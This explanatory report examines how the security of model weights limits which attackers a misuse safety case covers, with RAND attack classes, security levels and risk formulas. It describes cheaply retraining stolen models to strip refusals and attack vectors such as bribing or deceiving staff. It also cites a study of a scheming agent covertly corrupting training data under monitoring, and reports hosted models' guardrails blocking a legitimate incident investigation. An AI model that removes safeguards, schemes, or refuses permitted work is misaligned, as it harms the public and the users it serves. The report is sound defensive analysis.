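# How the security of model weights limits which attackers an AI misuse argument covers

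## What do misuse safeguards and weight security each protect?

Developers of the most capable AI models protect them in two separate ways. Misuse safeguards limit what people can get from a model through the developer's service. Weight security stops people from stealing a copy of the model and running it themselves. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model usually argues that its safeguards make harmful help so hard to extract that the release adds little risk. But someone who steals the model doesn't have to use the service, so this argument covers only attackers whom weight security keeps from stealing it.

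In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Weights, and what it means to serve a model

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. To produce text, a program uses these numbers in a great many multiplications and additions to compute the next piece of the answer from the user's words. Anyone with the weights and a compatible program can run the model and alter it. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in its report on securing model weights that developing the weights takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and that an attacker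 who took them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control and provide access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends text over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model on it and send back only the answer.

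This arrangement lets the developer intervene at several points. It can check who a customer is before opening an account. A classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) can read each request and block it. The developer has also trained the main model to refuse certain requests. A classifier can then check the answer before the customer receives it. Afterwards the developer can search its records for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and fix any weakness an attacker found. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how Google's AI laboratory handles severe risks, lists most of these measures as examples of what the laboratory may apply to a model with dangerous capabilities. Here, "API safeguards" means all of these measures, including refusal training.

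In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, deployed a set of this kind, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. The deployment half has the narrow purpose of stopping the model from assisting with long chains of work towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Above all, it aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a safeguarded model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests. Classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower checks run afterwards, and a bounty programme pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards. When somebody finds one, Anthropic expects to train a new classifier on similar attacks.

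The security half of ASL-3 has more than 100 controls against theft of the weights. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which makes such a large file harder to steal. These controls do not hinder a customer who has found a jailbreak. Google DeepMind likewise separates security measures from misuse safeguards, and its security measures also guard against unauthorised changes to the weights.

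### What happens to each safeguard after a theft

On a stolen copy, the fate of a safeguard depends on where it sits.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer's sign-up process | Gone: the thief needs no account |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models on the developer's servers | Gone, unless the thief chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The developer's records of use | Gone: no record reaches the developer |
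| Account bans | The developer's account system | Gone: there is nothing to ban |
| Repairs after a new jailbreak | The developer's servers | Never arrive: the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft |
| Refusal training | The weights | Travels with the copy, but further training can weaken or remove it |

Official testers routinely switch off a model's outer safeguards. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models ran closed American models without their system-level safeguards, which the public versions kept. The most capable of these models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. Still, because the safeguards were off, the result is a better guide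 to what the model could do for someone who stole its weights than for an ordinary customer.

The same difference affected a defender, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After a break-in in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the intruders' commands with hosted frontier models. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the guardrails blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware, and did in hours what would usually take days. Differences in the models' refusal training may explain part of the contrast. But no provider could block requests to a model running on Hugging Face's own machines, and the same would be true for someone running stolen weights.

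Refusal training is the one safeguard that a thief takes along with the weights, so a person who runs an unaltered copy will still meet refusals. But that person can keep trying jailbreaks without being monitored or losing an account, and can also retrain the model to remove the refusals. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". Its April 2026 framework goes slightly further, warning that release or tampering may enable "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

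This kind of retraining can cost very little. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) weakened the refusals of two open-weight models so that they could be used to study jailbreaks. Data and computing cost about $25 for the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 and about $9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion parameters. The retraining may not have removed refusals completely, and both models are small compared with the largest current ones.

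Retraining a larger model would cost more, but size alone does not make it infeasible. LMSYS (2026), the group behind a widely used program for running models, trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. The training was unrelated to refusals, but it shows that a group other than the developer could change the behaviour of so large a model in half a day. Researchers are looking for safeguards that would survive tampering, but they have studied these far less than the defences of closed models. Until such methods prove reliable, a cautious analysis should count refusal training as lost along with the other safeguards.

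### What a thief still needs

Stolen weights are useless without machines to run them on. The developers of the leading closed models mostly keep the models' sizes secret, so the best available guide to size is a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Uren notes that Kimi K3 ranked third on one widely followed index of model capability at its launch in July 2026. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

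Running Kimi K3 takes far more than a home computer. The weights have to fit in the memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that do a model's arithmetic, with room left for the text being processed. Before Moonshot published the weights, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a free serving program, estimated the minimum at 1,680 gigabytes of GPU memory. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the equivalent guide for a rival program, gives the requirement as 8 Nvidia B300 chips, 16 B200s or H200s, or 32 of the older H100s. A smaller model needs less. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* gives 8 B200s or 8 H200s as the smallest set-up for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

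An attacker doesn't need to own any of these. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that it served the model on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour and got the first answers eleven minutes after launch. Running it continuously for thirty days would cost about $46,000 at that rate. Hyperstack sells the service, and its quoted rate is for spot capacity, which is cheaper than reserved machines but which a provider can usually withdraw at short notice. A steady supply might therefore cost more. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for full-scale deployment, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, but a small group working on one project has very few users to serve and can manage with the minimum.

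Serving software is a less predictable obstacle. Free programs and step-by-step instructions exist for published models, but specialists still had trouble serving Kimi K3. LMSYS explains that most of its existing software applied directly to the previous Kimi model, whereas the new one departed from convention in several ways. The vLLM project rates the deployment "hard", and SGLang had fully verified only two of its many configurations on the final weights.

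A closed model may have an unusual design that nobody outside the company has described. A thief who took only the weights would then have to reconstruct the code that runs them. The amount of skilled labour this would take is unknown and depends on how many novel features the design has. It seems more likely that a thief would also take at least part of the code, since someone with enough access to copy the weights will often be able to reach the code too.

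These requirements screen out amateurs, but they do much less against the organisations most able to steal a well-guarded model, which probably have engineers and tens of thousands of dollars. The difficulty of running the model is therefore not a replacement for the safeguards that the theft removed.

### Safety cases and the attackers they cover

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A misuse safety case argues that people misusing a model will not push risk above a stated level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A misuse safety case usually concerns uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that is due to the model.

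Uplift depends on who the attacker is, so a developer making a misuse argument has to sort attackers into groups. An adversary class is a group of attackers with similar skill, money, time and access. One such class is "sophisticated non-state attackers", Anthropic's phrase for the main threat that ASL-3 addresses. RAND's report grades attackers more finely, in five levels. The adversary bound of a safety argument is the set of classes that the developer claims the model's protections will withstand. The developer's weight-security target is the set of classes that its security is meant to stop from stealing the weights. An excluded attacker is any class that the developer places out of scope.

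Suppose a developer hires skilled testers, who attack its API safeguards for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. The developer concludes that lone individuals and small criminal groups, the two classes in its adversary bound, would gain little from the model. But its security would stop a lone individual from stealing the weights and would not stop a well-connected criminal group. The testing is still sound, and it still supports the conclusion about lone individuals. It no longer supports the one about criminal groups, because such a group could get the model's help by stealing the weights, a route the testers never examined. More hours of the same testing would not fix this. The developer has to improve its security, show that criminal groups would gain little even with the weights, or remove those groups from the bound.

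It is hard to make a misuse argument that covers every attacker. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that private AI laboratories face threats from nation states that no company can address alone. Their agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society.

A developer can consider theft and still test its deployment safeguards against only part of the misuse risk it defines. Google DeepMind's framework defines misuse risk to include attackers who use "deployed or exfiltrated models" (exfiltrated means stolen). But its test for whether the deployment safeguards suffice concerns only the added likelihood of harm "from the proposed external deployment". The framework covers theft under a separate condition on the security of the weights. This separation is reasonable, provided that nobody takes a pass on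 the deployment test to mean that all misuse risk has been addressed.

The one partial exception to this separation is that results about refusal training still apply to a thief who runs the stolen model without altering it. But an attacker who can steal a frontier model and keep it running across dozens of chips could probably also manage a modification that cost researchers $9 on a smaller model. In practice, a test of API safeguards measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the developer's service, not how hard it is for an attacker who holds the weights.

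## Where does a misuse safety case rely on the weights staying secret?

In May 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and several partners, including the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a worked example of a misuse safety case. The institute's announcement, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes the example as one of several ways to estimate risk from safeguard tests. The developer and the model are imaginary. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 to spend who wants the model's help to make a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

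Such a novice could hardly break into an AI company. But the example still depends on the weights staying secret, because the novice could use a copy that somebody else stole. The researchers address this possibility in one sentence.

### From jailbreak tests to an estimate of risk

The hypothetical developer first has a "red team" attack its safeguards. The team is made up of hired specialists and members of the public who earn bounties. They receive many harmful requests similar to those a novice would make, and they may use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The developer measures how long the team takes to get useful answers, and adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans.

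It then feeds these times into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI assistant adds in a year. The model compares three situations: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with safeguards. In each situation the risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The curve *p(t)* gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after the attacker has spent time *t* on it, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of all lengths. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

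Experts estimate the success curves for no assistant and for the unsafeguarded assistant. The developer gets the curve for the safeguarded assistant by adding the delay that the red team measured:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, *r* is the number of requests the attacker has made, *Q* is the number made per day, and *E(r)* is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those requests answered. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day and needs 60 answers. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. This delay lowers the risk because some attackers will have given up by then.

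The published formulas appear to contain a misprint. The formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, but it should clearly use the separate no-assistant curve given in the definitions. As printed, the formulas would give an uplift of zero or less however dangerous the assistant was, because safeguards can only slow attackers down in these equations, so the safeguarded risk can never exceed the unsafeguarded risk.

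The researchers admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can choose cautious versions of all of them. For instance, the model assumes that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. The equation for delay also assumes that every attacker has to get past the safeguards. For someone using a stolen copy, *E(r)* is close to zero once the copy is running, and the success curve returns to the one without safeguards.

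### The claim that covers theft

The safety case has one top-level claim, C0, and three claims that support it.

| Claim | What it asserts | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise the risk from a class of harms above a set threshold | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1 | Only one pathway in that class could take the risk over the threshold | Expert judgement of capability tests |
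| C2 | If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold | Red-team results, the uplift model and a policy of correcting problems within one month |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts | The developer's procedures, and a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards |

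Nearly all the detailed evidence is for C2. It covers the red team's skill and pay, whether the test requests are realistic, and whether the model might behave differently during testing. The only support for C3 that could be relevant to theft is the judgement about outsiders.

It isn't clear that this judgement is about theft. A thief would copy the weights without removing anything from the developer's servers, so the classifiers would still run, the developer would still ban accounts, and C3 would remain literally true. Whether C0 remained true would depend on what "the assistant" means. If it means the developer's service, C0 could remain true after the theft, but it would not cover the harm that people do with the stolen copy. If it means the model wherever it runs, C2 is false, because the safeguards could all be in place while the copy raised the risk above the threshold. On either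 reading, the argument needs a premise about the weights unless it claims only that the service is safe.

Suppose the judgement does cover theft. It is plausible that nobody is both motivated and able to steal the weights to help novices, because novices can't steal them and a state that could has little reason to help amateurs make pathogens. The researchers use similar reasoning to dismiss data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data to change its behaviour, arguing that nobody who might do this would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. This works fairly well for poisoning, because an attacker would have to aim at that result. It works less well for theft, because a thief might want the model for commercial or military reasons and then sell the copy or lose control of it, which would benefit novices even if the thief never meant to help them.

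The novice's $30,000 budget would not rule out using a copy either. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for machines able to run Kimi K3, so the budget would buy more than 19 days of continuous use. The researchers assume that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so the machines could be off most of the time. Many novices probably couldn't set up the software, but whoever had the copy could run it for them and charge for access.

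### Why a one-month correction policy cannot repair a theft

The imaginary developer's policies are to test the safeguards before release, keep testing them afterwards, and correct a deployment within one month if its estimated risk is over the threshold. The correction might be a better classifier or, in an extreme case, tighter restrictions on who can use the model.

To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With the example's settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices who were partway through an attempt still needed time to finish. A developer that acted within one month would therefore have time to spare. These settings are illustrative, and the researchers accept that the policy would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

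After a theft, the developer might not know that it had anything to correct. Its red team attacks the model it serves to customers, and the theft would not change how hard those attacks are. If the developer did find out, adding a new classifier or even shutting down its service completely would not affect the stolen copy.

For the first month, though, the safety case should hold even if the weights are stolen. Part of C2 is a claim that the uplift model bounds the risk for at least the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. If every novice obtained a stolen copy today, the effect would be much the same as a complete failure of the safeguards, so the risk should still be below the threshold a month later. The problem comes after that, because in the simulation risk keeps rising after the jailbreak appears until it levels off at a higher value. A developer can interrupt that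 rise by fixing the jailbreak, but has no comparable way to interrupt the rise that follows a theft.

Society can still make an attack less likely to succeed or limit its damage, for instance by detecting outbreaks earlier. Such measures reduce *p(t)* or *D* in the uplift model, and they work whether the attacker is a customer or has a stolen copy of the model. The researchers place them outside the scope of their example.

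### Adding theft to the estimate

A developer that has completed the uplift model already has most of what it needs to include theft. Let *q* be the chance that novices obtain a stolen copy, which depends both on whether anyone steals the weights and on what the thief does with them. Then

risk = (1 − q) × R(safeguarded) + q × R(unsafeguarded)

The uplift model gives both values of *R*, so only *q* is missing. The formula also works for uplift, which is each value of *R* minus the risk without the assistant.

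The numbers in the following table are invented. They measure expected harm per year in arbitrary units.

| Situation | q | R(safeguarded) | R(unsafeguarded) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No possibility of theft | 0% | 1 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Small chance of theft | 2% | 1 | 50 | 1.98 |
| Safeguards twice as good | 2% | 0.5 | 50 | 1.49 |
| Perfect safeguards | 2% | 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Chance of theft halved | 1% | 1 | 50 | 1.49 |

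A 2% chance of theft nearly doubles the total risk. If the developer had set its threshold at 1.5, it would pass only by leaving theft out of the calculation. Even perfect safeguards would leave a total of 1.00, all of it from the stolen copy. Halving the chance of theft would lower the risk by as much as making the safeguards twice as good.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two values of *R*, so theft matters most for models whose safeguards reduce risk the most. If the unsafeguarded model carried a risk of only 3, a 2% chance of theft would raise the total from 1 to 1.04, an increase the developer could reasonably ignore.

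The formula is also rather crude. It treats *q* as the chance that every novice has a copy from the start of the year. A real copy might reach only a few people, and late, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because news of a leak might encourage more people to try, which would increase *a*, and further training might make the copy more useful than the model the experts assessed.

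Unlike a jailbreak, which a developer can repair, a copy of the weights that has spread stays available, so the chance that novices have one grows over time. If novices have a 2% chance of obtaining one each year, the chance that they have one by the end of the third year is almost 6%, and the same invented risks then give a total of about 3.9. In practice, the copy's uplift would probably shrink as equally capable models became freely available.

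### How two other works state the premise

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) is more explicit about the need for security, though it addresses a different danger, that of an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. One of its proposed arguments is that monitoring and other controls would prevent a disaster even if the system tried to cause one. The paper lists security against tampering and theft as an assumption of this argument, since a thief could run the system without the controls.

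They also say the security must match the interest of potential adversaries, including human insiders, the AI system itself and nation-states. This is much more demanding than judging that no outsider seems likely to interfere. Balesni and colleagues make the same assumption for arguments that a system has no harmful goals, because a thief could retrain the system.

Yet the outline of their worked example has no separate claim about theft. The example is about an imaginary agent that prepares training data inside an AI company and might secretly corrupt that data. The agent succeeds about half the time without controls and about 0.75% of the time with them. The closest the outline has to a claim about theft is the claim that the controls will remain consistent and effective. Leaving theft out is reasonable for this harm, since a stolen copy running elsewhere would normally have no access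 to the company's data, but it would not be reasonable for a harm the copy could cause from anywhere, such as helping to develop a pathogen.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) include weight security among the components of a misuse safety case. They list three ways to reach a dangerous capability: through the ordinary API, through an API that lets customers train the model further, and without any API, for example by stealing the weights. They then propose testing the protections across all three routes to assess the remaining risk.

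A developer following this plan could not stop at jailbreak tests, so it would expose the gap in the 2025 example. But the plan doesn't explain how to combine the results. The tests that Shah and colleagues describe are mostly attempts to get harmful output from a model or undo its training, and they acknowledge that methods for turning such tests into a number that could settle a deployment decision are underdeveloped. A developer would still have to estimate the chance of theft and combine it with the jailbreak results, using a formula like the one above or an attack tree (a diagram of the different routes to one harm).

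### Can a limited example leave theft out?

There are good reasons for the 2025 example's narrow scope. The researchers wanted to show how a developer could get from red-team results to a decision. They considered only API protections and novice attackers, and didn't claim to cover every danger. The AI Security Institute expects developers to adapt the method to other threats, and an example that covered them all would be much harder to follow.

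A safety case can have limits of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope includes the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch, the developer allows for a certain amount of improvement in the model's capabilities after release, and has to write a new safety case if the model improves more than that. A developer could treat theft the same way, by stating that the case holds only while the weights are secure.

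In the 2025 example, the researchers instead use the judgement about outsiders as evidence for C3. They assert that the safeguards will not be removed, rather than making this a condition that somebody has to check, and they cite no security measures or tests in support. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe, and one unsupported sentence would not meet that standard for a real model.

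How much support it would need depends on the threshold. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, counting a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unsafeguarded copy in the hands of novices would create a one in ten thousand chance of such an event per year. Then *q* would have to be below one in a thousand, even with perfect safeguards on the API.

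Another possible defence is that a thief can steal a model even if its developer never releases it, so an argument about the effects of release can leave theft out. This works as long as *q* is the same with and without release, because the term for the stolen copy then cancels out of the comparison. But release may well increase *q*. The developer has to put the weights on the machines that serve customers, and Shah and colleagues note that attackers can recover some information about a model's weights or design through the API. The defence also supports only the claim that release adds little risk, so the developer would still need a separate assessment of whether it can safely keep the model at all.

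So the omission is acceptable in a teaching example but would be a serious fault in a safety case for a real model. To fix it, the developer would add a claim that the chance of novices obtaining a stolen copy is below a stated value *q*, use *q* in the risk estimate, and state that the case no longer holds if the developer learns of a theft. Supporting the claim is much harder than stating it, because the evidence has to cover every attacker who might steal the weights and let them spread, including attackers far more capable than the novices the safety case is about.

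## How are attackers and security levels ranked?

A developer has to identify who might attempt a theft before estimating how likely one is. The commonly used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report mentioned earlier. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

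### Five classes and five levels

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Prior access and infrastructure | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely stop these |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2: can likely stop most of these |
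| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; only the insider has access to the target | SL3: can likely stop these |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely stop most of these |
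| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of these |

The figures are rough upper limits. An OC3 operation, for example, is no more capable than ten experienced professionals working for several months. Each class also includes the capabilities of the classes below it.

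The OC classes describe operations rather than attackers, so the same attacker can fall in more than one class. A capable criminal group falls in OC2 when it attacks targets at random and in OC3 when it concentrates on one. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. So a developer that excludes "state attackers" from its security target may be excluding fairly common OC4 operations as well as very rare OC5 ones.

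The scale also measures skill at breaking into systems, which has little to do with skill at misusing a model. The novice in the 2025 safety case had up to $30,000, three times the OC2 budget, but probably couldn't carry out even an OC1 operation. A trained virologist might be no better at hacking. If a misuse safety case groups people by their knowledge of biology, those groups therefore can't be matched one to one with the operational capacity levels in a security target. For each group of misusers, the developer has to work out who could steal the weights and pass them on to that group.

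### Where the estimates come from

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, information security specialists and employees of frontier AI companies. They used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 "attack vectors", or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribery and physical break-ins.

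Before including an attack vector, they looked for a real attack that had used it. If they found no public evidence of one, they accepted several experts' word that such attacks had happened, or a majority view that a new kind of attack was likely.

The experts then judged how likely an operation in each class would be to succeed with each vector. The scores run from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. Here are six of the 38 sets of scores, converted to those ranges:

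| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Using a large supply of software flaws unknown to the maker | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
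| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

In these estimates, an attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft may take several such steps, so the estimates are not probabilities of stealing the weights. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus the relevant defence where a vector involves defeating a particular one. A well-protected AI laboratory should do better on many of these rows.

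Across all 38 vectors, an OC1 operation scores above the lowest band on 10, OC2 on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all of them. The biggest increase is between OC2 and OC3, where the number of attacks a defender has to worry about nearly doubles. This is partly because OC3 combines criminal groups with insiders, and each score reflects whichever of them is better at that attack. Above OC3, the attacks mostly become more likely to succeed. OC3 has a better than 80% chance of success with two of the vectors, OC4 with nine and OC5 with 20.

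The scores are less precise than the bands suggest. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Nevo and colleagues describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. Their counts of the vectors feasible only for OC4 and OC5 also differ slightly, with eight in the text, about a dozen in the summary, and nine in the scores themselves.

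The experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because the most capable states hide their operations. Several national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Nevo and colleagues accept that their estimates may therefore be too low.

### What a security level claims

A system meets a security level if it would probably stop a given class of attack. For each level, Nevo and colleagues also provide a "benchmark", a list of measures that they think would roughly achieve this. A developer could reach the level with different measures, or could adopt every measure on the list and still fall short, for example by forgetting a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine.

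Nevo and colleagues call the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They define the security levels cautiously, especially the highest. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" that level's class of attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

To build the benchmarks, Nevo and colleagues put each measure against a particular attack vector into the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, so the SL3 list can omit a defence against an attack that would work for an OC3 group one time in five. They then adjusted the lists in discussion with the experts and added overlapping layers of defence, which may close some of these gaps. But a 20% cut-off is high for a model whose theft could contribute to a catastrophe.

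The definitions give no probability for "likely" and no number of attacks that a system should survive. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of stopping any one OC4 operation. If five such operations target it in a year and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer could still fairly say that its system would probably stop an OC4 attack. A safety case needs the yearly probability of theft, which no security level provides.

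A developer's stated security level also does not prove that it has reached that level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk about protecting the weights of closed models, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public, and the guess is now well over a year old.

More formal standards may be coming. NIST (2026), the American government's standards institute, listed talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and an SL5 standard in the agenda for a July workshop on AI data centres. An agreed standard would let an outside auditor check whether a developer had put the measures in place, but it would still take judgement to decide whether those measures would stop the intended attackers.

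### What SL4 and SL5 add

SL3 can mostly be reached with strict versions of familiar corporate security. SL4 has to withstand attackers who can exploit many unknown software flaws at once, so RAND advises developers to build protection into hardware at the most critical points rather than rely on software alone. It also recommends confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while the model is running. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

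SL4 also includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, copying out Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 144 days. The same connection could carry 125,000 characters of text per second, enough to serve 625 customers at 200 characters per second each. A small service could run within that limit, but a popular one would need a much faster connection, and a thief could use the extra capacity. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

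SL5 requires the developer to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except when they are in production use, and to match the protection given to the American government's most closely held secrets. The developer may also have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from exceptionally reliable suppliers. RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

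Some of the experts disagreed with this ranking. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, nobody can reach SL5. The disagreement is hard to settle because outsiders rarely learn which top-priority operations failed, or why.

Two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on work that takes years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and persuading chip makers to add security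 features. It lists additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new.

The draft has two nested zones. The outer one is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff can develop models and do research. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail, and anything too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted storage devices.

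This design covers training, research and the laboratory's internal use of a model. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking of a company close to automating AI research, for which using its best model internally may be worth more than selling access to it. But a misuse safety case is usually about a model the public can reach over the internet, so a developer could protect an internal model with this design and still be unable to claim SL5 for the model it serves to customers. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

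RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict separation between parts of the system and links that carry data in only one direction. It says developers could build them today with proven technologies. This is notably more optimistic than RAND's position in 2024, but a design doesn't show that a working facility would withstand serious attackers. RAND also recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, so the proposal doesn't show that an ordinary commercial service could reach SL5.

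The main obstacle may therefore be cost and organisation more than missing technology. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, which would give the United States the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. The proposal makes sense because SL5 takes a long time to prepare for. But a safety case written now can't rely on the option of reaching SL5 later for protection against an OC5 attack.

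RAND has also extended the scale beyond weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. Developed with 20 experts, it lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to this kind of knowledge. One is getting an employee to talk, because a person can explain some valuable ideas in a short conversation but could not convey a terabyte of weights that way.

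They give the insights their own levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and only ISL2, so a company that claims "level 4" now has to specify which scale it means. For misuse, the weights are usually the more urgent concern, because a thief can run a stolen model immediately but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn a stolen technique into a new model.

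### Does AI-assisted hacking make the classes out of date?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 in July 2026 without changing the numbers of people or the budgets. By then AI was already doing much of the work in some attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals, and it no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

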